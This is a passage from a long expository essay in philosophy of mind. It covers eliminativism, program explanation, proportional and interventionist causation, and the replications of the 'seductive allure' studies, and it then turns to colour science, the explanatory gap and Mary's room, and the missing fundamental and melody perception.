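Paul Churchland drew a more radical conclusion than Kim's. In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), he treats our everyday talk of beliefs and wants as a theory, usually called *folk psychology*, whose laws we learned as children and seldom state. For example, people who want something and believe that a certain act will get it tend to do that act unless something else matters more to them. A theory can be false, and if this one is, beliefs and wants might not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, does not exist. This view is called *eliminativism*. Patricia Churchland similarly argued in *Neurophilosophy* (1986) that psychology and neuroscience will correct each other as they develop, and that the everyday categories may not survive.

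Churchland had three complaints about folk psychology. First, it does not explain why we sleep, what mental illness is, or how somebody can hit a moving car with a snowball. Second, it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and people now use it to explain fewer things than when they attributed storms to the anger of the sea. Third, it does not fit with what biology and neuroscience have found out about us. Davidson expected no exact match between beliefs and brain states and did not count this against beliefs, but Churchland thought a theory was in trouble if it did not connect with neighbouring theories.

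A popular reply is that eliminativism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs must believe it. Churchland compares this to the argument of an imaginary defender of vital spirits, who says that anyone who denies they exist must lack one, and so must be dead and unable to assert anything. That argument assumes the disputed claim that only a creature with a vital spirit can be alive, and the reply to eliminativism similarly assumes that only believers can assert things.

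A better reply is that Churchland faults folk psychology for not explaining things it was never meant to explain. Nobody uses beliefs to explain sleep, and the rules of chess are no worse for not explaining why players get tired. Within its own domain, folk psychology predicts very well, which is why Dennett counts beliefs as real patterns. Its age isn't much of an objection either, since arithmetic is older and people still use it. Still, Churchland is right that folk psychology is open to correction. Psychologists might find, for example, that "memory" is several different things, which would change one part of the theory and leave the rest intact.

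### The cracked flask

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in "Program Explanation" (1990), accept much of what Kim says about causes but deny that explanation has to follow it. In their example, water boils in a closed glass flask and the flask cracks. A particular group of molecules caused the crack by striking the glass hard enough to break the bonds at one place. The water's temperature added no force to theirs, but it made it practically certain that some molecules would strike hard enough. If these had missed, others would have cracked the flask soon afterwards.

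Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs for* the crack, much as a computer program ensures that certain things happen in the machine although electrical states cause them. A *process explanation* names the states that caused the effect, while a *program explanation* names a higher-level property that ensured some such states would be present. Each gives information that the other lacks. Someone who knew only the history of the actual molecules would not know that the flask would have cracked even without them. Similarly, Ann's wanting the light on may ensure that she has one of many brain states, any of which would send her finger to the switch.

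One drawback of this account is that wants no longer seem to produce anything. Ann's want is relevant to the movement and explains it, but her brain state produces it. Anyone who objected to the exclusion argument because they thought that wants make things happen will feel that Jackson and Pettit have conceded the main point. A second problem is that molecules consist of atoms, and atoms of smaller particles, so the motion of a molecule may itself only program for the motions of its parts. If physics has no bottom level, it is hard to say what, on this account, produces anything.

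### The pigeon and the scarlet triangle

Stephen Yablo argues in "Mental Causation" (1992) that a higher-level property can explain an effect better than a lower-level one. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and she pecks when shown a scarlet triangle. She pecks because it is red. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored a blue one.

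Yablo calls his test *screening off*. One property screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Being red screens off being scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a triangle that was red but not scarlet. Being coloured does not screen off being red. A cause is *proportional* to its effect if it includes enough to bring about the effect and nothing the effect didn't require. The redness of the triangle is the proportional cause of Sophie's pecking.

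This bears on the exclusion premise. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the pecking, and being red is a different property from being scarlet. Yet nobody concludes that the redness did nothing, or that the pecking had two independent causes like the two bullets, because being scarlet is one way of being red. Yablo suggests that brain states are related to wants in somewhat the same way, so that the brain state's being a cause does not rule out the want's being one too. If Ann would have reached for the switch in any of the many brain states that amount to wanting the light on, her wanting is the proportional cause.

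Both halves of the suggestion are open to doubt. Scarlet and crimson are both red and differ in shade, but it is not obvious in what respect two brain states, perhaps in creatures as different as a person and an octopus, are two shades of the same want. Proportionality may also favor odd causes. Suppose that Sophie also pecks whenever someone tickles her chin. Then "the triangle was red or someone tickled her" covers every case in which she pecks, while "the triangle was red" leaves out the cases where she is only tickled. Laura Franklin-Hall (2016) has pressed a problem of this kind against interventionist accounts of higher-level explanation. The tickling has no place in an explanation of what Sophie did when nobody touched her, so a defender of proportionality must add a restriction, missing from the definition, on which properties count as candidate causes.

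### Changing one factor

James Woodward's *interventionist* account of causation starts from experiments. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds that one factor causes another if, in suitable circumstances, an intervention that changed the first would change the second. An intervention is a change made from outside that affects the outcome only by way of the factor in question. Christian List and Peter Menzies apply a closely related idea to the exclusion argument in "Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle" (2009). For them a factor *makes the difference* to an effect if two things are true:

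- if the factor were present, the effect would occur;
- if the factor were absent, the effect would not occur.

Suppose Ann wants the light on, and brain state N1 realises that want. A slightly different pattern of firing, N2, would also amount to wanting the light on. In a third state, N3, she would not want it on.

| Case | Does Ann want the light on? | Brain state | Does her finger go to the switch? |
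|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | N1 | Yes |
| A few neurons fire differently | Yes | N2 | Yes |
| She is happy in the dark | No | N3 | No |

The want passes both tests, because Ann's finger moves in both cases where she has it and stays still where she does not. N1 passes only one. If Ann had not been in N1, the smallest change would have put her in N2, and her finger would have moved anyway. So the want, not the exact brain state, makes the difference. List and Menzies point out that this reverses Kim's reasoning, because here the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

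Some evidence suggests that brains work like this. In "Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms" (2008), Woodward describes how Richard Andersen's group recorded neurons in monkeys and could predict from the overall firing which target an animal was about to reach for. Many different combinations of individual firings corresponded to a reach for the same target.

Critics have replied that no one can intervene on a want while holding everything else fixed, because by supervenience any change in the want requires a change in the brain. If an experiment had to hold the brain fixed, nobody could show that a want causes anything. Woodward answers that experimenters need to hold fixed only the other causes that might explain the result, such as a noise that startled Ann, and that the brain state realising her want is not a separate cause of that sort. This seems reasonable, but someone who thinks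 that the want and the brain state compete as causes will say that it assumes the point at issue.

The table also has a limit, since it counts only against explanations that cite the exact state N1. A neuroscientist could instead cite the whole range of states that move the finger and contrast it with the range that does not, and that explanation would also pass both tests. But to find the boundary between the two ranges, she may have to use the want to sort the states, much as the physicist with the peg had to sort her results by width. So the interventionist reply works against the claim that wants make no difference, but it doesn't show that neuroscience could never draw the same boundary in its own terms.

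### Where the lower level explains better

List and Menzies's result holds only where the effect would still have occurred if the substrate had been slightly different. Whether this condition is met is a question of fact, and often it isn't.

Breakdowns are the most familiar case in which a lower-level explanation is better. A man who has had a stroke wants to lift his arm and believes that he can, but the arm stays on the bed. His reasons don't explain why it didn't move, but a blocked artery does. If Marr's cash register gives the wrong total, the owner won't find the fault by studying the laws of addition, but may find a broken tooth on one of the wheels. Neither explanation has to go down very far. The doctor needs to know about the artery and would learn nothing more from a list of the particles in it.

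Exceptions to psychological rules raise a related problem, which Jerry Fodor discussed in "Special Sciences" (1974). Thirsty people usually drink water that is in front of them. Some exceptions are psychological too, as when someone is fasting or suspects poison. But a patient with rabies may be desperately thirsty and unable to swallow because his throat goes into spasm. Even the most careful description of his beliefs and desires would not predict the spasm, so specifying when the rule fails requires terms from outside psychology. Fodor did not think this made the rule worthless, since nearly every science outside physics has rules of this sort.

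Lower-level explanations can also be more precise. According to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, the pressure of a gas depends only on its volume, temperature and amount. The law ignores the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, which is why one equation serves for so many gases. Van der Waals's equation corrects for both. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, it gives a pressure less than half a per cent lower than the ideal law does. In a one-litre container, the ideal law gives 24.6 atmospheres and van der Waals's equation gives about 22.1, a difference of ten per cent. An engineer designing a tank would want the second figure. Similarly, Ann's wanting the light on explains why she reached for the switch, but not why she took 310 milliseconds rather than 290. The temperature of the water doesn't explain why the flask cracked near the neck either,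 but a tiny flaw in the glass might.

Sometimes one high-level description covers cases that need different treatment. Suppose two people feel listless and have lost interest in their work, one because of grief and the other because of an underactive thyroid. Thyroid hormone will help only the second, so a doctor who knows only that they feel low can't tell which of them to give it to.

John Bickle uses cases like these to support what he calls *ruthless reductionism*, the policy of intervening at the lowest level possible, currently the molecular level, and then looking for a change in behaviour. In one well-known experiment, a rat in a pool of cloudy water has to learn the location of a hidden platform. Drugs that block a certain type of receptor on its neurons impair this learning, which shows that the receptors matter. But a receptor on its own doesn't contain a map of the pool. It contributes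 to one only as part of a neuron, in a network, in a brain region that works with others, and the same type of receptor does other jobs elsewhere in the brain. Explaining how blocking the receptors affected the rat therefore requires describing these larger systems as well as the molecules.

### Do people prefer lower-level explanations?

If lower-level explanations are only sometimes better, it is useful to know whether people can tell when. Some evidence suggests that irrelevant lower-level detail impresses them. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) tested 147 online workers and 112 undergraduates. The researchers took 24 findings from six sciences, ranked from physics up through chemistry, biology, neuroscience and psychology to social science, and wrote four explanations of each finding. Two were good, and two were bad in that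 they gave no reason why the phenomenon occurred. One good and one bad explanation stayed within the finding's own science, and the other two added some information from the science below. Experts in each field had confirmed that the added information explained nothing further.

One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when they see another male. The good explanation was that they are defending territory against a rival. The bad one was that they are looking for mates, and that such bobbing is common in the mating season. The added sentence linked aggression with testosterone. Each participant rated twelve explanations from −3 to 3, either all with an added sentence or all without one.

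Explanations with the irrelevant information scored 1.26 on average, and those without it scored 1.04. The difference between good and bad explanations was over five times as large (1.76 against 0.53), so people could still tell them apart. The addition raised ratings most clearly for psychology, with weaker trends for the four sciences below it. For social science it lowered them, from 1.13 to 0.90. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that people generally like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. The social science result does not fit that conclusion well, and they suggest that people may have a low opinion of psychology, the science below it. Some of the additions may also not have been entirely irrelevant. A reader who did not know that testosterone is associated with aggression has learned something about lizards, even if it does not explain the bobbing.

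FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat the study in the team's journal article on the effect. The attempt found no significant difference between explanations with and without the added information (p = .376). It was one of 176 replications by students on a graduate course, and Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) judged 49% of these successful in *Eleven years of student replication projects*. This failure shouldn't count for much, because the attempt also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (p = .062), which had been a very strong effect in the original.

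The three preregistered online experiments of Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, are more damaging. The researchers used materials that were similar to the originals, and in some cases identical, but could not reproduce the effect. They think it may be weaker than people had supposed and may be changing over time. Since the original difference was also small, with a confidence interval that nearly reached zero, the general preference for lower-level information now looks doubtful.

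The narrower claim, that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychological findings more attractive, has held up better. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople. In the paper's own preregistered online study of 430 people, added neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But its classroom results were partly the opposite. Over several years, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one explanation of the same finding from −2 to 2. A good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and only 0.28 with it, while a bad one stayed close to zero either way.

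*Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation* reports an experiment in another setting where causally irrelevant details also made explanations less appealing, although people still preferred concrete details to abstract versions of them. That preference seems to conflict with Yablo's proportionality, which favors "red" over "scarlet" as the cause whenever the exact shade makes no difference. But Yablo's claim is about which cause fits the effect, and people may like an explanation for other reasons.

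Even people who are attracted to lower-level explanations do not seem to want the lowest level available. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) gave 82 people descriptions of findings and asked which methods would help scientists explain them. The options ranged from analysing atomic structure to analysing statistics about whole societies, and participants could choose as many as they liked. They mostly chose methods from the finding's own science or the one immediately below it, and were especially likely to choose the study of neural activity for questions about psychology.

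## Colour: what wavelengths explain and what they leave out

Vision science shows that wavelength alone doesn't determine what colour we see, although textbooks give yellow light a wavelength of about 580 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and red light one of about 700. If a colour were just a wavelength, it would be about the simplest case of a high-level property explained by its substrate.

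### A yellow with no yellow light in it

The human retina has three types of cone, the cells we use to see colour. Each type responds to a wide range of wavelengths, but one is most sensitive to long waves, one to middle and one to short. To calculate how strongly a cone responds, we multiply the energy of the light at each wavelength by the cone's sensitivity at that wavelength, then add up the results:

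R = Σ E(λ) × S(λ)

Here E(λ) is the energy at wavelength λ, S(λ) is the cone's sensitivity there, and Σ is the sum over all visible wavelengths. The response R is a single number, so it can't be used to identify the wavelengths that produced it. The eye in effect reduces the spectrum to three numbers, one for each type of cone, and very different spectra can produce the same three. Lights or surfaces that look the same despite having different spectra are called *metamers*.

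One test for red–green colour blindness uses a pair of metamers. Pure yellow light at 589 nanometres, the colour of a sodium street lamp, lights one half of a disc. A mixture of green light at 546 nanometres and deep red light at 670 lights the other half, and the person adjusts the mixture until the two halves match. The long-wave cones have about 90% of their peak sensitivity at 589 nanometres, 93% at 546 and 4.9% at 670. The middle-wave cones have about 49%, 100% and 0.3%. The short-wave cones hardly respond to any of these lights, so a match only requires the long-wave cones to respond equally to both halves and the middle-wave cones to do the same.

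| Light | Long-wave response | Middle-wave response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit at 589 nm | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 0.46 units at 546 nm | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 9.6 units at 670 nm | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| The mixture of 546 and 670 nm | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The mixture needs a lot of red because the cones are very insensitive at 670 nanometres. Both halves look the same yellow, although the mixture contains no light near 589 nanometres and a prism would separate it into red and green. People with unusual cones choose different proportions, which is how the test detects them.

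So light can look yellow without containing a "yellow" wavelength, and some colours, such as magenta, don't correspond to any single wavelength. This doesn't count against substrate explanation in general, because cones are as physical as light. In Yablo's terms, the cone responses are the proportional cause of the match, because any other spectrum that produced the same responses would also have matched.

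### Land's coloured papers

The three cone responses to a patch don't determine its colour either. Edwin Land showed this with a collage of coloured papers, described in "The Retinex Theory of Color Vision" (1977). He lit the collage with three projectors of adjustable brightness, one each for long-, middle- and short-wave light. He measured the light reaching the eye from, say, a white paper, then adjusted the projectors until a green paper sent the eye the same amount of light in each of the three bands. People still saw the green paper as green.

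Land proposed that the visual system compares each patch with its surroundings, separately for long, middle and short waves. Suppose a paper reflects 20% of the long-wave light that falls on it, and the papers around it reflect 40% on average. If Land halves the brightness of the long-wave projector, all the papers send less long-wave light to the eye, but the first still sends half as much as its neighbours. The comparison gives roughly the same result under different lights, so a tomato looks red both in the kitchen and in the garden. This stability is called *colour constancy*. It is not perfect, and a jacket that looks navy under shop lights may look black outdoors.

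### Why nothing looks reddish green

Some colours look like mixtures, such as orange, which looks both reddish and yellowish, and purple, which looks both reddish and bluish. But red, yellow, green and blue each have a version that looks unmixed, which colour scientists call a *unique* hue. And no ordinary colour looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish. Unwin (2011), in *Why Do Colours Look the Way They Do?*, explains these facts by the opponent-process theory of the nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering. On this theory, the visual system combines the cone signals into a red–green channel, a yellow–blue channel and a third channel for light and dark. Activity in the red–green channel rises above its resting level when we see something reddish and falls below it when we see something greenish. It can't do both at once, so nothing looks reddish green. We see a unique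 hue when only one of the two colour channels is active, and a mixed one when both are.

This also explains why the yellow in the colour-blindness test, a mixture of red and green light, looked neither reddish nor greenish. According to the theory, the red and green lights push the red–green channel in opposite directions and cancel out, leaving only the yellow signal in the other channel.

Some evidence is awkward for the theory. In 1983 Crane and Piantanida used an eye tracker to hold the border between a red and a green area still on the retina, so that it faded from view. Some people then reported seeing a reddish green. Unwin replies that the brain's visual cortex was probably filling in the area, so the channels between eye and cortex may still work as the theory requires. Recordings that Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie made in monkeys in 1984 raise a more serious difficulty. They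 found two sets of opponent cells on the way to the cortex, but one set contrasts a pinkish red with blue-green, and the other violet with yellow-green. These are not quite the pairs in Hering's theory, so the physiology of the unique hues is less settled than Unwin suggests. This doesn't affect the general idea that one signal can't rise and fall at the same time.

### What is a tomato's redness?

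Scientists can agree on all this and still disagree about what colours are. Byrne and Hilbert (2019), in *Objectivist Reductionism*, hold that a surface's colour is a type of reflectance, the proportion of light that the surface reflects at each wavelength. A tomato's reflectance stays much the same when the lighting changes, and so does its apparent colour. Their view also fits the fact that many animals use colour. A ptarmigan's white winter plumage, for example, protects it only from predators that can detect colour differences.

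Two surfaces can look exactly the same shade of magenta in daylight even if one reflects 70% of the light around 500 nanometres and the other reflects none. Such pairs, called metamers, might seem to refute the view that colours are reflectances. Byrne and Hilbert answer that a shade is a broad type of reflectance, which includes many specific ones, just as "rectangle larger than a page" includes rectangles of many sizes. They accept that each specific reflectance is then also a colour, though one nobody can see.

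The main objection is that people with normal vision disagree. The philosopher C. L. Hardin imagines a table covered in chips that run from blue-green to green. You and a colleague each pick the one that looks unique green, neither bluish nor yellowish, and you pick different chips. If unique green is a type of reflectance, at most one of you can be right. Byrne and Hilbert compare this to two desk thermometers that read 70 and 68 degrees, where one may be right even if nobody in the office can tell which. But thermometers can be checked against, say, melting ice, and nobody has proposed an equivalent check for unique green. Byrne and Hilbert think we may never know which type of reflectance a colour is. Their position is consistent, but it means measuring reflectances won't show which of them are green unless we also ask how they look.

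An older view avoids the problem with metamers by holding that being red is a disposition to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. Two surfaces that look the same magenta in daylight are then the same colour, whatever their reflectances. However, in *Physicalism and objective colour*, Levine (1998) reports Hardin's objection that there is no principled way to say which observers and conditions are normal. Byrne and Hilbert add that no chip looks unique green to every normal observer, so if this view were right, nothing would be unique green.

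Hardin concludes that colour belongs only to experience and that no object is coloured. This view is popular among scientists. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, quote a leading vision textbook that calls colour a psychological property of our experiences, and they say that their own view is probably a minority one among colour scientists. An obvious objection to Hardin is that tomatoes look red, so if he is right, our eyes mislead us whenever we see a colour. Byrne and Hilbert find this odd but not incoherent, since illusions happen. They suspect that some people reach Hardin's view by confusing representing redness with being red. An experience of a tomato can represent redness without being red, just as the word "red" can be printed in black ink. If they are right, calling colour a property of experience doesn't tell us where redness is either, though Hardin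 can still say that nothing has the property that tomatoes seem to have.

More measurements of light or cones probably won't settle this dispute, because all sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree about which of the things involved in seeing a tomato, if any, is its redness. All sides also rely on facts about how things look, which are even harder to explain physically.

### From the mill to the explanatory gap

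In *Monadology*, begun in 1714, Leibniz imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged until we could walk into it as into a mill. Inside we would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that would explain a perception. He concludes that perception must belong to something without parts. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, notes that it is unclear how the argument is supposed to work and that scholars have read it in several ways. The argument is weak if its point is only that a visitor wouldn't notice any perceiving. A visitor to an enlarged cash register would see only turning wheels, but she could work out from their movements that the machine was adding. The argument also isn't specifically about how things look or feel, because Leibniz counts unconscious states as perceptions too.

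Suppose instead that the visitor enters an enlarged eye and brain while its owner looks at a tomato. She could calculate the cone responses and predict which other surfaces would match the tomato, but it isn't obvious that she could work out what red looks like. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, called this problem the "explanatory gap". He compares the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Before we knew about molecules, we thought of heat as whatever makes mercury expand, feels warm and so on. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do these things, which leaves nothing about heat to explain except how warmth feels. C-fibres might similarly explain how an injury makes us pull away, which is part of our idea of pain. But our idea of pain also includes how it feels, and Levine argues that nothing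 about C-fibres explains why their firing should go with that feeling instead of some other.

Levine makes the same point about colour. Let R be the full physical story of what happens when we look at a ripe apple, and G the story for a cucumber. It seems just as easy to imagine G going with the experience we have of apples, and R with the one we have of cucumbers. Levine thinks that if R explained why apples look as they do, we wouldn't find this swap so easy to imagine.

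Levine accepts that an experience may be identical with a physical state even though we can't see why, since something can be imaginable and still impossible. But he thinks the explanatory gap would prevent us from knowing which state it was. Suppose we met aliens who behaved exactly as we do when in pain, but whose nervous systems used hydraulic valves instead of C-fibres. We couldn't tell whether they felt what we feel, because we wouldn't know which features of C-fibres mattered to the feeling.

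One possible reply is that all explanation stops somewhere, and that the link between brain states and experiences may be a basic fact, like the strength of gravity. As far as Levine knows, nobody can derive that strength from anything more basic, yet physicists do not think this leaves falling bodies unexplained. Levine answers that only highly organised systems such as brains have experiences, and that it would be odd to find a basic fact at that level. Elsewhere in nature, if materialism is true, facts about complicated things follow from facts about simpler ones. He admits that he has no general account of when a demand for further explanation is appropriate.

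### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson at first drew a stronger conclusion than Levine's. In *The Qualia Problem*, Jackson (1982) imagines a man called Fred who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look identical to everyone else, and who sorts them the same way whenever we shuffle them. To Fred, the two groups differ as much as yellow and blue do. Jackson says we could learn everything physical about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what his extra colour is like.

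Jackson's other example, Mary, has become much more famous. She is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, watching a black-and-white television, and who has learned everything physical about how people see colours. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. His *knowledge argument* runs roughly as follows:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
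2. When she first sees red, she learns a new fact about it.
3. So there are facts about colour vision that are not physical.
4. So physicalism is false.

Many physicalists reject the second step. Some say that Mary gains an ability, such as recognising or imagining red, and that someone could know all the facts without having it, just as reading everything about swimming doesn't make you able to swim. This is true, but when Mary sees a tomato she might also think "so this is how it looks to other people". That thought seems capable of being true or false, which would make it more than an ability.

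The *phenomenal concepts* reply allows for such thoughts. Carruthers (2004), in *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'*, argues that we have concepts for recognising our experiences directly, as in "this experience again", which have no logical connection with our concepts of neurons or behaviour. However detailed a physical account we hear, we can always think that it could be true without *this* being present, so the gap would seem unbridgeable even if the experience were entirely physical. For Carruthers, two different thoughts can concern the same fact, as "I am holding up five fingers" and "the number of fingers I am holding up is the smallest prime above three" do. Likewise, Mary may gain a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

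Carruthers holds that a reductive explanation can succeed without explaining every such thought in its original terms. Astronomers now explain why the sun *appears* to cross the sky to people on a turning earth, rather than why it crosses. Similarly, he thinks scientists could explain why we can recognise our experiences, why they seem private and indescribable, and why there seems to be a gap. But astronomers can explain everything they still believe about the sun, whereas Mary will go on believing that red looks like *this*, and on Carruthers's account her belief cannot be derived in those terms from the physical explanation. He concedes that this difference is significant. His argument gives a good reason not to treat the gap as evidence against physicalism, but someone who wanted to know why red looks like this will probably feel that he has answered a different question.

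Jackson's *Postscript on Qualia* later rejects his own argument. It holds that our opinions about our experiences shouldn't go beyond what is needed to explain how we came to hold them. Mary comes to know what red is like through purely physical causes, so she has no good grounds for thinking she has learned something non-physical. In 1982 Jackson had held that the felt qualities of experience have no effects on the physical world. If so, Mary would say "so that's what red is like!" whether or not her experience had any such quality, so her remark is poor evidence that it does. This counts against the argument, but it doesn't give anyone a way to work out from the physical facts how red looks.

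### Explaining a look without reducing it

Unwin argues that both sides expect too much of an explanation. Reducing chemistry to physics requires statements that link the two, such as "a carbon atom is an atom with six protons". Nobody asks why carbon has six protons and not seven, because an atom with seven would be nitrogen. Reducing colour experience would require a statement of the form "someone sees red if and only if their brain is in such-and-such a state". That statement does seem to need explaining, and it is what Levine wanted explained. Unwin concludes that instead of a reduction, we should look for connections, mostly between one appearance and another, that make the appearance of colours less puzzling.

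Unwin points out that we are much less puzzled by other experiences, even though nobody has reduced them either. Few people worry that a light getting brighter for them might be getting dimmer for someone else, or that a sound getting louder for them might be getting quieter for others. A painfully dark light is hard even to imagine. Unwin thinks we can easily imagine swapped hues because hues don't have an obvious internal structure. If scientists found enough structure in them, a swap of red and green might come to seem as far-fetched as a swap of bright and dim.

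Differences between hues may rule out a swap that nobody could detect, but Levine objects that they don't explain how the hues look. Unique hues would have to change places with unique hues, or people would disagree about which colours looked mixed. If red and yellow look warm, and green and blue cool, warm hues would also have to change places with warm ones. That leaves only a swap of red with yellow and green with blue, which people would notice because yellow is much lighter than red. Unwin agrees that yellow's lightness doesn't explain its hue, because lightness and hue can vary separately. But he thinks a link between the warmth of red and the warmth we feel on our skin would explain more, especially if scientists found a matching connection in the brain, though he admits that there isn't much evidence of one.

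Unwin's model for a better explanation is the music synthesizer. A trumpet and a clarinet playing the same note equally loudly differ in *timbre*, a quality that we recognise easily but find hard to describe. A synthesizer has settings for features such as how quickly a note starts and how many higher frequencies it contains, and each timbre corresponds to a combination of settings. Musicians who know the settings can often predict how a new combination will sound, such as a note that starts like a piano's and continues like a violin's. They can also work out how an unfamiliar sound was made by listening to it. The settings therefore help to explain why a timbre sounds as it does, although nobody has reduced the experience of hearing it to anything else.

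He then sketches a synthesizer for hues with three switches. The first is set to 1 for unique hues and 2 for mixed ones. The second is set to 1 for warm, −1 for cool and 0 for neither. The third uses the same values for a "sharp" or citrus-like quality that most people he has asked find in yellows and greens. Red is then (1, 1, −1), green (1, −1, 1) and orange (2, 1, 0). The eight hues on his colour circle take up eight of the 18 possible combinations, and he suggests that some of the others might describe hues nobody has seen. A more refined version might describe the "cool red" that Levine thinks we could conceivably see. In this version, though, switching red from warm to cool gives (1, −1, −1), which is blue, so a cool red would need at least one more switch.

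Unwin is right that a good explanation needn't be a reduction. The synthesizer helps people understand sounds, and opponent processing, if it is correct, explains why orange looks related to both red and yellow. But the musicians could predict a new sound only because they had heard others, and Mary has never seen any hue. She could learn from the settings for red how it differs from green and orange, but that isn't enough if she doesn't know how any of them look. Unwin acknowledges that his settings mainly show how experiences are related to one another, so they narrow Levine's gap but don't close it. He also sees a danger in judging explanations by how well they remove puzzlement, since becoming less curious is the easiest way to remove it.

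### Having no reason to look red

The arguments about Mary all concern a quality of experience. Even if someone explained that quality in physical terms, the tomato would still have no reason of its own for looking red. Evolution may explain why ripe fruit is red, for example because the colour helps animals find it and spread its seeds, but the fruit doesn't regard this as a reason to be red.

Reasons become relevant when people act on a colour or form beliefs from it. The pupil in Wittgenstein's example paints a patch red because red matches the teacher's sample. That match is a reason to paint the patch red, but not a reason for red to look as it does. The redness of a tomato can be your reason for believing that it is ripe. If a friend then tells you that the greengrocer has hung a red lamp over the stall, you have a reason to give up that belief, but the tomato may go on looking just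 as red. Nothing in the evidence about light, cones or colour experience suggests that how a colour looks ever responds to reasons as a belief does.

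## Sound and music: frequencies, melodies and the reasons heard in them

People argue about how a piece of music should go, and sometimes the argument changes how one of them hears it, whereas no argument changes how someone sees the redness of a tomato. Yet music is also vibrating air, which physicists can measure as well as they measure light. It is therefore a good place to look for something physical that people understand by reasons.

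### A pitch with nothing at its frequency

Even a single note can have the pitch of a frequency that is absent from the sound. If a loudspeaker plays three pure tones together, at 600, 800 and 1,000 hertz (vibrations per second), many people hear one note with the pitch of a 200-hertz tone. A string or voice that vibrates 200 times a second produces sound at 200 hertz, the *fundamental*, and also at 400, 600, 800 and so on. These frequencies are its *harmonics*. The loudspeaker plays the third, fourth and fifth harmonics without the fundamental, so psychologists call the effect the *missing fundamental*. It is why a man's voice, with a fundamental of perhaps 120 hertz, still sounded deep on old telephone lines, which cut out nearly everything below 300 hertz.

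In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz thought the ear supplied the missing tone. Two loud tones can produce a third in the ear at the difference between their frequencies, so tones at 600 and 800 hertz can produce one at 200. Such difference tones exist, but they can't be the whole explanation. In the 1950s J. C. R. Licklider added low-pitched noise that would have drowned out a real tone at the missing frequency, and listeners still heard the pitch. In 1962 Jan Schouten and colleagues started with tones at 1,800, 2,000 and 2,200 hertz, which people also hear as a pitch of 200 hertz, and raised each tone by 40 hertz. The differences were still 200 hertz, but the pitch rose to about 204.

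That odd figure makes sense if the auditory system finds the harmonic series that best fits the tones. The ninth, tenth and eleventh harmonics of 204 are 1,836, 2,040 and 2,244, all within four hertz of the tones played. Another theory relies on timing. Nerve fibres tend to fire at a particular point in a vibration, so the gaps between firings are multiples of the time one vibration takes. The gaps are 1.67, 3.33 and 5 milliseconds for the 600-hertz tone; 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5 for the 800-hertz tone; and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the 1,000-hertz tone. The shortest gap common to all three is 5 milliseconds, which corresponds to 200 hertz.

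Researchers still disagree about which theory is right, or how to combine them. But some of the processing must happen beyond the ear, because Houtsma and Goldstein showed in 1972 that people hear the missing fundamental even when one harmonic goes to the left ear and another to the right. In 2005 Bendor and Wang found neurons in the marmoset auditory cortex that responded both to a pure tone and to its harmonics played without it.

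So a pitch need not match any frequency in the sound, just as a light can look yellow with no yellow wavelength in it. The pitch can still be explained physically. The combined wave repeats 200 times a second, and an account of the wave, the nerves and the brain predicts the pitch that people hear. Levine would say that this account omits how the note sounds to us. It doesn't omit any reasons, because nobody hears the 200-hertz pitch for a reason, and people still hear it after learning that the loudspeaker isn't playing that frequency.

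### The same tune from different notes

In 1890 the Austrian philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels argued from melodies that a whole can have a form, or *Gestalt*, that its parts lack. A singer who starts a tune on a different note changes every frequency, but listeners still recognise the tune. If she sings the original notes in a different order, they no longer hear the same tune, even though the frequencies are the same. So the tune cannot be just a collection of notes.

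The opening of "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" is the same melody whether it starts on middle C or on the F sharp above, even though the two versions in the table have no frequencies in common.

| Words | Starting on C (Hz) | Starting on F sharp (Hz) | Ratio to first note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baa, baa | 261.6 | 370.0 | 1.00 |
| black sheep | 392.0 | 554.4 | 1.50 |
| have | 440.0 | 622.3 | 1.68 |
| you | 493.9 | 698.5 | 1.89 |
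| an- | 523.3 | 740.0 | 2.00 |

A tune stays the same when every frequency is multiplied by the same number, but not when the same number is added to each. Adding 100 hertz to every note of "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" shrinks the leap from "baa" to "black" from seven semitones to about five and a third, an interval that no two keys on a piano produce.

Ehrenfels was right that a tune is not a set of particular frequencies. But frequency ratios and note durations are physical relations too, and software can use them to identify a song that someone hums. The tune is multiply realised within physics, and in Yablo's terms the pattern of ratios is the proportional cause of someone recognising the song.

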